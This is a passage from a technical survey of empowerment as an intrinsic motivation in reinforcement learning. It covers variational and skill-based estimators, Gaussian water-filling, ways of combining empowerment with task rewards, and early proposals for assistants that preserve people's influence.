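Computing $Z$ directly would mean listing every sequence again. Mohamed and Rezende instead train a network $h(a\mid s)$ to approximate $\omega^*$ and a second output $\psi(s)$ to approximate $\ln Z(s)$, by minimising the squared difference between $\beta \ln q$ and $\ln h + \psi$. After training, the empowerment of a state is $\psi(s)/\beta$, which takes a single pass through the network to compute. Both $q$ and $h$ produce a sequence one action at a time, so computation grows linearly with the horizon, not exponentially.

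They compared the estimates with exact values in three worlds of at most 400 states. The agent had five actions and a horizon of five steps, and the networks received only 20-by-20-pixel images. The maps of estimated and exact scores peaked in the same places: the centre of a large room, the centre of a cross-shaped room, and the area near the doors between two rooms. In the two-room world, a line fitted to the estimates had a slope of 1.00 and lay 0.083 nats (0.12 bits) below the true values, with an R² of 0.90. The remaining scatter could change the order of states with similar scores.

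The larger tests had no exact values for comparison. In one, lava flowed into a maze, and an agent that moved towards higher estimated empowerment walled itself off with a brick. In another, empowerment was highest near a key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door that the key opened. A third agent, a ball in a physics simulation, learned to roll away from a predator.

All of these agents learned by carrying out the source's action sequences themselves. To score a person's situation this way, an assistant would need the person, or a simulated stand-in, to carry out the sequences. The contrastive estimators of 2024 and later instead learn from records of what people did.

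### When the decoder is weak

A weak decoder lowers the score of every state by the average divergence in that state, which may be large in one state and small in another. Suppose the decoder is only roughly trained in the room with one door. When the door is open, the decoder assigns probability 0.7 to the door action and 0.1 to each idle action. When the door is shut, it assigns 0.1 to the door action and 0.3 to each idle action. The bound falls from 1 bit to 0.67 bits. The room with the slightly unreliable lamp has a capacity of 0.92 bits, so if the decoder is exact there, that room ranks above the room with the door. An agent guided by these estimates would prefer places where a network can easily infer actions from outcomes, even if other places offer more influence.

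Training the source can make this worse. It gives less weight to sequences that the decoder fails to recognise, so the agent tries them less often and the decoder gets fewer examples to learn from. The estimate may settle on a small set of easily recognised sequences. It is also not guaranteed to be a lower bound, because $\psi$ is the output of a fitted network and can exceed the value it approximates.

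Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, found a case in which Mohamed and Rezende's method ranked states incorrectly. For a pendulum observed through images, it failed to give the upright position a high score, although empowerment peaks there. For a ball in a box, it produced the correct map, with the highest scores in the middle. Zhao and colleagues did not determine whether the decoder or another part of the training caused the failure, and they were testing the method against one of their own.

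### Skills as the input of the channel

An agent that commits to a fixed sequence cannot correct its course, so an open-loop estimate can miss most of its influence in a noisy world. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, kept the bound but changed the input of the channel. The input is now a *skill* $z$, a latent variable that selects one of several learned policies $\pi(a\mid s,z)$. (They call these policies options.) The agent starts in $s_0$, draws a skill from $p(z\mid s_0)$ and follows its policy to a final state $s_f$. A decoder then estimates from $s_f$ which skill it was. The agent's reward is

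$$r = \log q(z\mid s_0,s_f) - \log p(z\mid s_0)$$

The average of $r$ is the variational bound with $z$ in place of $a$. Reinforcement learning trains each policy to increase $r$, which pushes each skill towards end states that no other skill reaches. Learning to reach given goals fits the same scheme, with the goal in place of the skill.

In the first experiment, the agent moved on a grid where a random push followed one step in five. It had 30 skills, drew them with equal probability, and ended each with probability 0.05 per step, so each lasted about 20 steps on average. The reward is $\log_2 30 = 4.91$ bits if the decoder identifies the skill with certainty, and zero if it does no better than chance ($q = 1/30$). After training, the skills led to different, clearly localised parts of the grid.

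The number of skills also limits the estimate, because 30 skills can't transmit more than 4.91 bits. On the open grid of the early experiments, a state has 61 cells within five steps, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. An estimator with 30 skills could give that state the same score as one with only 30 reachable cells.

A second experiment showed why feedback matters. A narrow corridor led to an open square whose cells alternated in colour like a chessboard. Only left and right moves were safe on one colour, and only up and down moves on the other. Any other action sent the agent to a corner from which it rarely escaped. Safe moves sometimes failed, leaving the agent in place, so an agent that didn't observe its position soon lost track of which colour it was on.

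Suppose a move fails one time in five. An agent following the best fixed sequence then survives each step after the first with probability 0.8, and survives a six-step sequence with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%. An agent that looks at its cell before each move always survives. Gregor and colleagues computed exact open-loop empowerment for one to six steps and found that it was low in the square and fell as the sequences grew longer. An agent guided by open-loop empowerment would have stayed in the corridor. With closed-loop skills, the agent learned to reach different places throughout the square.

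Gregor and colleagues count only skills that the agent knows how to use, arguing that an option is useless to an agent that can't learn it. A state's score can therefore rise as the agent practises there, even if the world doesn't change. They add that an agent should seek the states where it expects to have the most control after learning.

### Process empowerment

When actions respond to states, the mutual information between them also reflects the states' influence on the actions. If someone leans left whenever the wind blows from the left, their leaning carries information about the wind but does not cause it. *Directed information* counts only the influence of earlier actions on later states. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) explains that it equals mutual information when communication flows in only one direction. Salge and colleagues credit Philippe Capdepuy with proposing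 directed information for closed-loop empowerment in 2010 and with showing, for one example, that feedback raises the empowerment score.

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, object that skill-based methods only bound or estimate closed-loop empowerment. They define an exact quantity, *process empowerment*, which measures the influence an agent has by choosing a whole policy. They derive equations for computing it and prove that it equals open-loop empowerment when the world is deterministic.

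Tiomkin and colleagues compare the two measures on a windy bridge, in a hallway with obstacles and random disturbances, and in a race against an opponent that occasionally works against the agent. In these settings a disturbance can have irreversible consequences, so a measure based on fixed action sequences makes the agent's position look worse than it is. They report that process empowerment was the more robust guide and let them transfer solutions from deterministic worlds to noisy and partly adversarial ones.

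The method currently works only in discrete worlds. There are also far more policies than action sequences. An agent with four actions has 16 two-step sequences, but if its first action can lead to any of ten states, it has $4 \times 4^{10}$, or about 4.2 million, two-step policies, because a policy can choose a different second action in each state.

### Gaussian channels and water-filling

For continuous systems there is a special case in which the capacity has an exact formula, so that neither a decoder nor a bound is necessary. Near a given state, small actions have roughly proportional effects. The final state is then approximately

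$$s_T \approx \bar{s}_T + G(s)\,a + \eta$$

where $\bar{s}_T$ is the state that results if the agent does nothing, $a$ is the list of all actions up to the horizon, and $\eta$ is Gaussian noise. Each entry of the matrix $G(s)$ specifies how far one coordinate of the final state moves per unit of one action. A singular value decomposition splits $G(s)$ into independent directions with gains $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, which act like separate telephone lines of different quality. With unit noise, the capacity is

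$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p_i \ge 0,\ \sum p_i \le P}\ \frac12\sum_i \log_2\!\left(1+\sigma_i^2 p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the *power* (average squared size) of the probing actions in direction $i$, and $P$ is the total power available. (Zhao and colleagues print $\sigma_i$ where the standard formula has $\sigma_i^2$.) The capacity would be infinite without a limit on power.

The best allocation is $p_i = \max(\mu - 1/\sigma_i^2,\ 0)$, with $\mu$ chosen so that the powers add up to $P$. Engineers call this *water-filling* because it resembles pouring water into a tank whose floor has height $1/\sigma_i^2$ in section $i$. The water settles at level $\mu$, and its depth in each section is the power for that direction.

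Suppose the squared gains are 4 and 1 and the total power is 1. The floor heights are 0.25 and 1, so the powers add up to $2\mu - 1.25 = 1$, which gives $\mu = 1.125$. The stronger direction gets a power of 0.875 and the weaker one 0.125:

$$\tfrac12\log_2(1 + 4 \times 0.875) + \tfrac12\log_2(1 + 1 \times 0.125) = 1.085 + 0.085 = 1.17 \text{ bits}$$

Splitting the power equally gives $\tfrac12\log_2 3 + \tfrac12\log_2 1.5 = 1.085$ bits. If the total power were below 0.75, the water level would not reach the higher floor, so the weaker direction would get no power.

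The difference of 0.085 bits is enough to change a ranking. A second state with squared gains of 2.3 in both directions has a capacity of 1.10 bits, which an equal power split achieves. The first state has a higher capacity, but an estimator that always splits the power equally would rank the second state higher.

An earlier shortcut kept the Gaussian assumption but allowed an action's effect to be nonlinear. *Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) represents the outcome of each action as a Gaussian and the mixture over all actions as a single Gaussian, then computes the divergence between them with a formula. On a simulated pendulum with known dynamics, the score was highest when the pendulum was upright and motionless.

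However, a single Gaussian can overstate influence. If an agent can send a ball to one of two places, each 10 noise widths from the midpoint, the true score is 1 bit, but the Gaussian formula gives $\tfrac12\log_2 101$, or 3.3 bits. The Gaussian estimate grows as the places move further apart.

### The upright pendulum

A pendulum scores highest when upright because gravity moves it further in the direction of a small nudge, whereas gravity pulls a hanging pendulum back. For a frictionless pendulum one metre long, a nudge that adds 0.1 radians per second to its speed changes the angle half a second later by about 0.073 radians at the top and 0.032 at the bottom. The gains in $G(s)$ are therefore larger at the top, so the same range of actions leads to a wider range of distinguishable outcomes.

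The calculation adds noise only to the final state. If it also included disturbances partway through, such as gusts of wind, the advantage of the upright position would shrink, because a gust also has a larger effect at the top. The same amplification makes an upright pendulum easy to knock over. A high score means that small actions have large effects in that state, whether or not the agent intended those effects.

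Deriving $G(s)$ by hand requires equations of motion, which are not available for most robots or for images. Zhao and colleagues use networks to learn it from samples. One pair of networks maps observations into a latent space (a compact list of numbers) and back, another pair does the same for action sequences, and a further network outputs $G(s)$ for each state. Training penalises errors in reconstructing the inputs and in predicting the later latent state. Water-filling over the singular values of $G(s)$ then gives the score, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm uses as its reward.

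In their tests, only this method consistently balanced the pendulum. The other two methods tested were Mohamed and Rezende's and a later variational method by Karl and colleagues, whose map of scores did resemble the analytical solution. With images of 64 by 64 pixels, the new method again gave the highest scores when the pendulum was near the top, and it trained a policy that swung the pendulum up and balanced it. On a cart with a pole, the final result was similar to the one achieved with rewards written for the task. With a horizon of 64 steps, the method also kept a simulated one-legged robot, the Hopper, standing throughout a 200-step evaluation.

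Zhao and colleagues call their estimator unbiased, which is true only if the dynamics are linear and Gaussian in the latent space. Otherwise the estimate can be too high or too low. The formula also doesn't fix the scale of the latent space. Stretching the space while leaving the noise unchanged would raise every score, so scores in bits from separately trained networks can't be compared directly. Zhao and colleagues compared normalised maps instead.

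### One distribution for probing and acting

In the linear-Gaussian approach, the probing actions usually vary around zero, as though the agent were otherwise going to do nothing. The agent then acts by a separate rule. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (Chung, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement in the controller from *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2024). That controller pushes the system in the direction that increases empowerment fastest. Finding that direction requires second derivatives of the dynamics, which take a lot of computation and are often unstable.

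Chung and colleagues let the probing actions vary around a planned sequence $\bar{u}$:

$$\mathcal{E}(x_0) = \max_{\Sigma_u}\max_{\bar u}\ \tfrac12\ln\left|F(x_0,\bar u)\,\Sigma_u\,F(x_0,\bar u)^\top + \Sigma_\epsilon\right|$$

Here $F$ replaces $G$ and describes the effect of small deviations from the plan, $\Sigma_u$ is the spread of those deviations, and $\Sigma_\epsilon$ is the noise. A different plan takes the system through different states, where deviations may have larger effects. The controller needs only first derivatives. It generates many variations of the current plan, scores each one using water-filling, improves the plan, carries out its first action, and starts again from the new state.

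The method still uses the spread around the plan only to compute the score, because the agent carries out the planned action itself. It adds an evaluation of influence along the agent's intended path, so the score applies to a plan as well as a state.

In the first test, Chung and colleagues dropped the Hopper so that it fell over. Their controller got it up again and kept it in a crouch, which scored higher than standing straight. The earlier type of controller produced scores that fluctuated wildly and failed to stabilise the Hopper.

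They then combined empowerment with a task reward that the system earns only while a pendulum is within 0.1 radians (about six degrees) of upright. All systems started hanging down. The table lists the share of time the pendulum spent within that range after the swing-up phase, averaged over ten runs, first with empowerment alone and then with the task reward added. Each of the four rows is a standard way of generating and improving plans.

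| Planning method | Single pendulum | Cart-pole | Double pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shooting | 50% → 95% | 22% → 79% | 0% → 0% |
| Predictive sampling | 49% → 78% | 81% → 100% | 0% → 86% |
| Cross-entropy method | 59% → 100% | 76% → 99% | 3% → 46% |
| Path integral control | 23% → 93% | 24% → 60% | 0% → 0% |

With the task reward alone, every method failed on every system, because random variations of the plan almost never reached the top. Adding empowerment gave the search a value it could increase before reaching the top. This is strong evidence that empowerment can guide a search towards a goal, although the task was balancing a pendulum, where empowerment is already highest at the goal.

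Chung and colleagues report that the controller is very sensitive to the horizon, and that a longer horizon isn't always better. The controller also needs many simulated plans, while methods with a carefully designed task reward can solve harder problems, such as walking and handling objects, with fewer plans.

### Central states and unknown goals

An agent that seeks empowerment might be better prepared for whatever goal it receives later. Ji and colleagues examine this idea in *The Geometry of Empowerment*. They use closed-loop skills as the input and read the future state at a random time, with nearer times more likely. Each skill then produces a distribution over future states. Effective empowerment is the average divergence of these distributions from their common average:

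$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\; D_{\text{KL}}\!\left[\,p^\pi(s_+\mid s_0,z)\ \big\|\ p^\pi(s_+\mid s_0)\,\right]$$

Potential empowerment is the largest value that any set of skills can achieve from $s_0$. Ji and colleagues interpret it as the radius of the region of distributions that the agent can bring about, so a state with high potential empowerment lies at the centre of a large region. An agent seeks potential empowerment by moving to such a state, and the skills it uses from there realise effective empowerment.

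They also show that drawing skills uniformly does not reduce the attainable maximum. If the best distribution gives one policy half the weight and two others a quarter each, four equally likely skills can reproduce it, with two running the first policy and one running each of the others. Uniform sampling does not cause the problem here that it caused for raw actions, because training can change what each skill does.

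Ji and colleagues prove that, in worlds with a finite number of states, potential empowerment sets a lower limit on how well an agent can adapt to an unknown reward function. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) report experiments consistent with this result in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*. Agents that they first trained to seek empowerment on a grid learned to reach assigned goals faster. At a horizon of 32 steps, nearly all cells had the same empowerment score, so Schneider and colleagues used a weighted sum of the scores at many horizons, with smaller weights for longer ones.

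The proof assumes that the distribution of reward functions is isotropic, meaning that it favours no direction in the space of possible rewards. When the distribution favours some rewards over others, a state can have high empowerment and provide no ability to adapt. Human goals are not isotropic, since people care far more about whether they can leave a building than about how beads are arranged on a tray.

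Continuous worlds pose a further problem, because a state can have unlimited empowerment while allowing almost no useful adaptation. For example, a lever that can move a pointer to any of a million distinguishable positions within one millimetre gives about 20 bits of empowerment. If the reward changes smoothly with the pointer's position, moving the pointer a millimetre hardly changes the reward.

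### Training agents to seek potential empowerment

Most skill-learning methods train skills from a fixed starting state and don't look for states that would allow more skills. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, use the skills to estimate the empowerment of states and train a second policy to find the states where it is highest. Their algorithm, *Skills Estimate Empowerment* (SEE), adapts an existing skill-learning method in which a classifier identifies the skill from the change between two states. They train the classifier on pairs of states separated by a random interval, so it also captures delayed effects.

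A value network $V$ predicts the classifier's average score over the rest of a skill. To score a state $s_0$, SEE draws $K$ skills at random and averages their predicted values:

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}(s_0) = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K} V(s_0;\, s_0, z_k)$$

With an exact value function and enough draws, this is a lower bound on potential empowerment. A learned network can still overestimate it, as $\psi$ could in the 2015 method.

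In each training episode, the agent first follows the policy for getting high scores, then carries out a randomly chosen skill from the state it has reached. It therefore does not have to practise skills from every possible starting state, but the estimates for states it seldom visits depend on how well the networks generalise.

Ji, Lin and colleagues tested SEE in three simulated settings. In Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter, the player must eat, drink, gather materials and fight. It has 17 actions, and each observation contains 1,345 numbers. In AntSoccer, a four-legged robot can kick a ball, and in BuilderBench, a gripper can move three cubes. Ji, Lin and colleagues compared SEE with the methods of Mohamed and Rezende and of Zhao and colleagues, and report that SEE worked at this scale and the older methods did not. Early in training, agents in the survival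 game made tools and built shelters at night, when enemies appear.

These agents received no reward for building, but the designers chose which parts of the state counted. In the survival game, Ji, Lin and colleagues counted only the player's inventory. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent with precise control over its health would have skills for lowering it. In BuilderBench they counted only the positions of the cubes. In AntSoccer they ran one version that counted all 42 coordinates, including the robot's joint angles, and another that counted only the ball's position.

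## From 2019: adding a task to empowerment

A designer can add a task to an empowerment calculation in three ways. They can add a reward for the task to the score, restrict or reweight the action sequences that the estimate counts, or choose which features of the future state count. Ji, Lin and colleagues took the third approach and counted only the player's inventory, which steered their agent towards making tools without rewarding it for doing so.

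A small map helps to compare them. An agent in an open hall can stay there or leave through any of seven exits. Six lead to side rooms, each with a single door back to the hall. The seventh is a one-way gate into a corridor, where the agent can wait or walk on to the target. The agent loses one point for every move until it reaches the target, which ends the task.

| Place | Reachable in one move | Empowerment | Moves to target |
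|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | hall, six side rooms, corridor | 3 bits | 2 |
| Side room | same room, hall | 1 bit | 3 |
| Corridor | corridor, target | 1 bit | 1 |
| Target | target | 0 bits | 0 |

Empowerment alone ranks the hall above the corridor, and the task alone ranks the corridor above the hall.

### A reward added to the score

According to Bellman's optimality principle, the value of a state is the best attainable sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, added a third term:

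$$V^*(s) = \max_{\pi,\,q}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\alpha R(s,a) + \beta \log\frac{q(a\mid s',s)}{\pi(a\mid s)} + \gamma V^*(s')\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the weights of reward and empowerment, $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1, and $q$ is a decoder that estimates the action from the states before and after it. With an exact decoder, the average of the logarithm is the mutual information between one action and the next state. Empowerment is measured over a single step, but the values add up over time, so a state's value is also higher if it leads to states with many options.

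The policy $\pi$ is both the probing distribution and the agent's behaviour, so the middle term is effective empowerment. The best policy has the form

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log q^*(a\mid s',s) + \frac{\gamma}{\beta}V^*(s')\right]\right)$$

Leibfried and colleagues find it by alternating between $q$ and $\pi$, as in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, within each update of the values. They prove that the procedure converges to a unique set of values. It reduces to ordinary reward maximisation when $\beta = 0$, and to one-step empowerment when $\alpha = 0$ and $\gamma = 0$.

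The reward changes the probing distribution as well as the total. In the room with one door and three idle actions, suppose opening the door earns a reward worth 3 bits and only one step counts. The best policy then opens the door with probability 8/9, and the mutual information falls to 0.50 bits, although the room's capacity is still 1 bit. A larger reward for opening the door would lower the formula's empowerment value further.

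Leibfried and colleagues also describe a version that avoids this. It first learns a policy for empowerment alone, then adds that policy's mutual information in each state to the task reward as a bonus. The task cannot affect the bonus, which would stay at 1 bit in the room with the door. They call the shared-policy version *empowered actor-critic* (EAC) and the separate-bonus version *actor-critic with intrinsic empowerment* (ACIE).

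They first checked the values on a 16 by 16 grid with nine actions and a goal in the lower left. With empowerment alone, the values were highest in the open upper right and low in corners and dead ends. As they shifted weight to the reward, the high values moved to the goal. In another grid, where reaching the goal ended the episode, empowerment alone gave the goal a low value because an agent can't influence anything after the episode ends.

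Leibfried and colleagues then tested both methods on simulated robots, with ten runs per task. EAC and ACIE learned faster at first than the comparison methods on three pendulum tasks. EAC also sped up early learning on a four-legged robot, and ACIE did so on the one-legged Hopper and a humanoid. Neither was consistently better than *soft actor-critic* (SAC), a standard algorithm that adds a bonus for varied actions. They attribute this to conflicts between reward and empowerment, because a task can give high rewards in states with low empowerment. They had set $\alpha$ to 10 and $\beta$ to 0.1 after trials on two of the tasks, so empowerment had a small weight even after tuning.

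SAC's bonus is the entropy of the agent's actions, which does not depend on their effects. In the room with the door, choosing uniformly among the four actions gives 2 bits of entropy, although the actions have only two outcomes. The comparison with SAC therefore tests whether counting outcomes is better than varying actions. Counting outcomes was only sometimes better on these tasks.

In *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, Kobayashi (2026) points out two other drawbacks of a bonus. A change in its weight takes effect only after the agent has learned new values, and the agent may settle on a policy that doesn't serve the original task. Kobayashi instead trains the policy on the task, draws several candidate actions from the policy, and favours those with higher empowerment. Because empowerment scores are typically larger in some states than in others, the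 method divides each score by the average over the candidates before choosing.

On the map, a weighted sum like the one Du and colleagues use for assistants scores the hall $-2\alpha + 3\beta$ and the corridor $-\alpha + \beta$. The corridor ranks higher when $\alpha > 2\beta$, that is, when one point counts for more than 2 bits.

An agent that collects the bonus at every move needs a stronger incentive to leave the hall. Suppose the bonus is each place's one-step empowerment and $\gamma = 0.95$. Staying in the hall forever is worth $20(3\beta - \alpha)$, while walking to the target is worth $(3\beta - \alpha) + 0.95(\beta - \alpha)$. The agent leaves only if $\alpha$ exceeds about $3.1\beta$. When $\alpha$ is between $2\beta$ and $3.1\beta$, the corridor itself scores higher than the hall, but the agent still does better by staying in the hall and collecting 3 bits per move.

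This calculation matches ACIE, where the bonus depends only on the agent's location. Under EAC, an agent that always stays in the hall receives no bonus, because an action that never varies carries no information. It would have to wander between the rooms to receive one.

### Reweighting the action sequences

A sequence that leads away from the target counts as much towards the hall's 3 bits as one that leads to it. Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2020), in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, changed this by restricting the probing distribution. They first solve the task, which gives each action sequence $a$ a value $Q(s,a)$: the expected total reward if the agent carries out the sequence and then acts optimally. *Goal-directed empowerment* is the capacity under a minimum average value:

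$$\max_{p(a\mid s)} I(A;S'\mid s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[Q(s,A)] \ge \bar{Q}(s)$$

The constraint applies to the average, so poor sequences may keep some weight if better ones compensate for them. To compute the result, Catenacci Volpi and Polani change one step of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. Where the original multiplies the weight of sequence $i$ by $2^{d_i}$, theirs multiplies it by

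$$2^{\,d_i + \mu Q(s,\,i)}$$

and then normalises as before. (They use powers of $e$. With powers of 2, $\mu$ is the number of bits that one point is worth.) The multiplier $\mu$ corresponds to the threshold $\bar{Q}(s)$. At $\mu = 0$ the result is ordinary empowerment, and as $\mu$ grows, only the best sequences keep any weight. Each state has its own threshold, and Catenacci Volpi and Polani found that a general rule for setting the thresholds would produce adjustments that are hard to compare between states. They therefore use the same $\mu$ everywhere.

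In a world without chance, the weight of each reachable place is proportional to $2^{\mu Q}$, where $Q$ is the value of the best sequence that leads there. With $\mu = 1$, the hall's probing distribution puts 1/3 on the corridor, 1/6 on staying, and 1/12 on each side room, which gives 2.75 bits instead of 3. The corridor's distribution puts 2/3 on the target and 1/3 on waiting, which gives 0.92 bits.

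Both scores approach zero as $\mu$ grows, but the hall's goal-directed empowerment stays higher because the hall always offers more ways to make acceptable progress. Catenacci Volpi and Polani likewise warn that an agent that seeks higher goal-directed empowerment may not reach its goal. They therefore define a separate policy that looks one move ahead and adds up the immediate reward, the goal-directed empowerment of the next state, and $\mu$ times the average value of the sequences counted there.

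On the map, the immediate reward is −1 whether the agent stays in the hall or enters the corridor, so only the other two terms matter. The table lists goal-directed empowerment, then the sum of those two terms.

| $\mu$ (bits per point) | Hall, bits | Corridor, bits | Hall, sum | Corridor, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.95 | 0.98 | 1.23 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 2.75 | 0.92 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
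| 3 | 1.05 | 0.50 | −5.71 | −2.83 |

The preference reverses at exactly 1 bit per point, half the weight required when reward and empowerment are simply added. In that sum, the six side rooms raise the hall's score by their full contribution to its empowerment, and only the hall's own distance from the target lowers it. Here the average value includes the side rooms, which are further from the target, so the options that raise the hall's empowerment also lower its value.

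EAC's policy has the same mathematical form. If $\mu Q$ replaces the terms for reward and future value in its formula, an EAC agent in the hall with $\mu = 1$ would visit the side rooms on half its moves. Catenacci Volpi and Polani use these probabilities only for scoring, and their agent takes the action with the highest sum.

The experiments used grids in which a move went as intended 80% of the time and slipped sideways otherwise. On a 9-by-9 grid with a horizon of two steps, average empowerment was 1.93 bits at $\mu = 0$, and the sequences counted were on average 1.78 points worse than optimal. At $\mu = 128$, the agent took the shortest routes, and goal-directed empowerment was close to zero in almost every cell. Four cells kept about 0.4 bits because each had more than one nearly optimal sequence. At $\mu = 0.25$, the agent still reached the goal but went through cells with high empowerment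 where it could.

In a larger maze, cells on the straight routes to the goal scored lower than the cells beside them, and the score fell further as the agent approached the goal. This happens because only one way forward is best on a straight route, while several action sequences do about equally well from a cell to the side. This makes the score less useful for measuring how well placed an agent is for its task, since the best-placed cells can score lowest.

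Another grid closely resembles the hall and corridor. The shortest route to the goal led through a narrow tunnel, and every other route was much longer. In Catenacci Volpi and Polani's units, the agent stopped at the entrance at $\mu = 0.03$, stopped one cell inside at 0.04, and went through at 0.17. They interpret the stopping as caution, because an agent that waits at the entrance can still respond if the goal changes, but the agent never arrives if the goal stays the same.

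They also tried to make the method self-consistent by recomputing the task values from the new policy and repeating the process. The results oscillated, so they compute the task values once and keep them fixed. Somebody must therefore specify the task before the method can score anything, and an assistant that doesn't know the person's goal cannot do that.

### Goals as the input of the channel

An agent can also prepare for many goals at once. In *goal-conditioned reinforcement learning*, it receives a goal $g$ from a distribution $p(g)$ at the start of each trial and learns a policy $\pi(a\mid s,g)$ for reaching it. Choi, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Empowerment as Representation Learning for Goal-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that this is a form of variational empowerment. The goal takes the place of the skill $z$, and the objective is the familiar bound

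$$\mathbb{E}_{g\sim p(g)}\left[\log q(g\mid s) - \log p(g)\right]$$

where $s$ is a state that the agent visits while pursuing $g$. Skill-learning methods train the decoder $q$. Choi and colleagues instead fix it as a Gaussian centred on the state, with a constant spread $\sigma$. Its logarithm is then

$$\log q(g\mid s) = -\frac{\lVert g - s\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

so maximising the bound means getting as close as possible to the assigned goal. The term $-\log p(g)$ does not depend on what the agent does, because the designer has fixed the goal distribution.

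That distribution is the probing distribution in this setting, and training does not adjust it towards capacity. It determines which outcomes the agent learns to produce and how much each failure counts. It also limits the mutual information, as the number of skills did. With a single goal, the mutual information is zero. The average distance to the goal still distinguishes good states from bad ones then, but it measures success at the task rather than influence.

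On the map, suppose the goal is the target with probability $\tau$ and otherwise a random side room, and each trial either succeeds or fails. With one move, an agent succeeds with probability $1 - \tau$ from the hall and $\tau$ from the corridor, so the hall is better when $\tau < 1/2$ and the corridor is better when $\tau > 1/2$. With two moves, an agent can reach every goal from the hall, and the corridor matches it only at $\tau = 1$. Work in 2026 applied a related idea to people by averaging attainment over a family of goals they might have.

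With the fixed decoder, the reward doesn't change during training, which makes learning stable. But Choi and colleagues note that this decoder generally gives a very loose bound on mutual information. To tighten the bound slightly, they let the agent learn a separate spread for each dimension. In a test with a moving point, random forces disturbed one of two dimensions. The learned spread was 0.368 in the calm dimension and 1.648 in the disturbed one, so by their reward formula an error in the calm dimension lowered the reward about 4.5 times as much as an equal error in the other. In a ten-dimensional version, the agent learned to reach goals in the calm dimension faster than with a fixed spread.

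This adjustment helps an agent that should concentrate on what it can control. It would suit an assistant less well, because a person may care most about something that is hard to control, and the learned weights would lead the assistant to neglect it.

Tighter bounds do not necessarily improve goal reaching either, because skills can become easier to tell apart without becoming more useful for the goals someone has in mind. Choi and colleagues adapted *hindsight replay*, which relabels a failed trial with a goal that fits the state the agent reached. On a simulated humanoid with 1,000 skills, this raised the share of skills that the decoder identified correctly from 10% to 76%, but the error in reaching target velocities rose from 0.33 to 1.57. On another robot, both measures improved.

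### Choosing which features count

The task can also enter at the far end of the channel. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, write this choice as a matrix $C$, which they call a sensor. The output of the channel is no longer the final state $s_T$ but the reading

$$y = C\,s_T + \eta$$

where $\eta$ is noise. In the Gaussian approximation, $C\,G(s)$ replaces the matrix $G(s)$ of effects that the actions have on the state, and water-filling then works as before. If $C$ is the identity matrix, the reading includes the full state.

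For example, suppose the state from the earlier water-filling calculation has a squared gain of 4 for forward movement and 1 for sideways movement, with a total power of 1. The comparison state has a squared gain of 2.3 in both directions.

| Sensor | Gains 4 and 1 | Gains 2.3 and 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and sideways | 1.17 bits | 1.10 bits |
| Forward only, $C = (1\ \ 0)$ | 1.16 bits | 0.86 bits |
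| Sideways only, $C = (0\ \ 1)$ | 0.50 bits | 0.86 bits |

When only sideways movement counts, the first state loses more than half its score and drops below the comparison state, although neither the agent nor the world has changed. $C$ can also weight features differently. If it doubles the sideways reading while the noise stays the same, both squared gains become 4 and the first state's score rises to 1.58 bits.

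Shah and colleagues expect different sensors to produce different behaviour, but they did not vary the sensor in either of their experiments. Two linked pendulums each sensed only their own angle in one experiment, and the members of a simulated flock each sensed only their own heading in the other.

On the map, a sensor that reads the agent's location gives 3 bits for the hall and 1 bit for the corridor. A sensor that reads only whether the agent is at the target gives 0 bits for the hall, because the agent can't reach the target from there in one move, and 1 bit for the corridor. If the designer averages the two scores with a weight $w$ on the target sensor, the hall gets $3(1-w)$ and the corridor gets 1, so the corridor scores higher when $w > 2/3$. With a horizon of two moves, the agent can reach the target from either place, so the target sensor gives 1 bit for both.

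At the target, the target sensor gives 0 bits because the task has ended and the reading can no longer change. An agent that maximised this score would walk down the corridor and stop one move short of the target, where it can still choose whether to reach it.

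## 2020 to 2022: assistants that score what random human actions could reach

An assistant often has no task to add to the score, because it doesn't know what the person wants. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, suggested that a robot could instead protect and increase the empowerment of the people around it. The three laws, from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, require robots to keep people from harm, obey orders and preserve themselves, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani doubt that a robot could follow rules written in ordinary language, since even lawyers argue about what counts as harm. Empowerment is a channel capacity, which a robot can calculate without defining harm.

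### Protecting a person's influence

Salge and Polani replace each law with a channel capacity. The capacity from the person's actions to the person's sensors stands in for safety. The capacity from the person's actions to the robot's sensors, which they call *transfer empowerment*, stands in for obedience, because it is high when the robot responds reliably to the person. The capacity from the robot's actions to its own sensors stands in for self-preservation.

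In one of their simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's path but doesn't harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam, because the person can then walk past. It is low when the robot stands right beside the person and gets in the way. The robot has a reason to block the beam only while the person is close enough to get past it within the horizon. The robot needs no rule about lasers, but it does need an accurate model of how the laser limits the person's movements.

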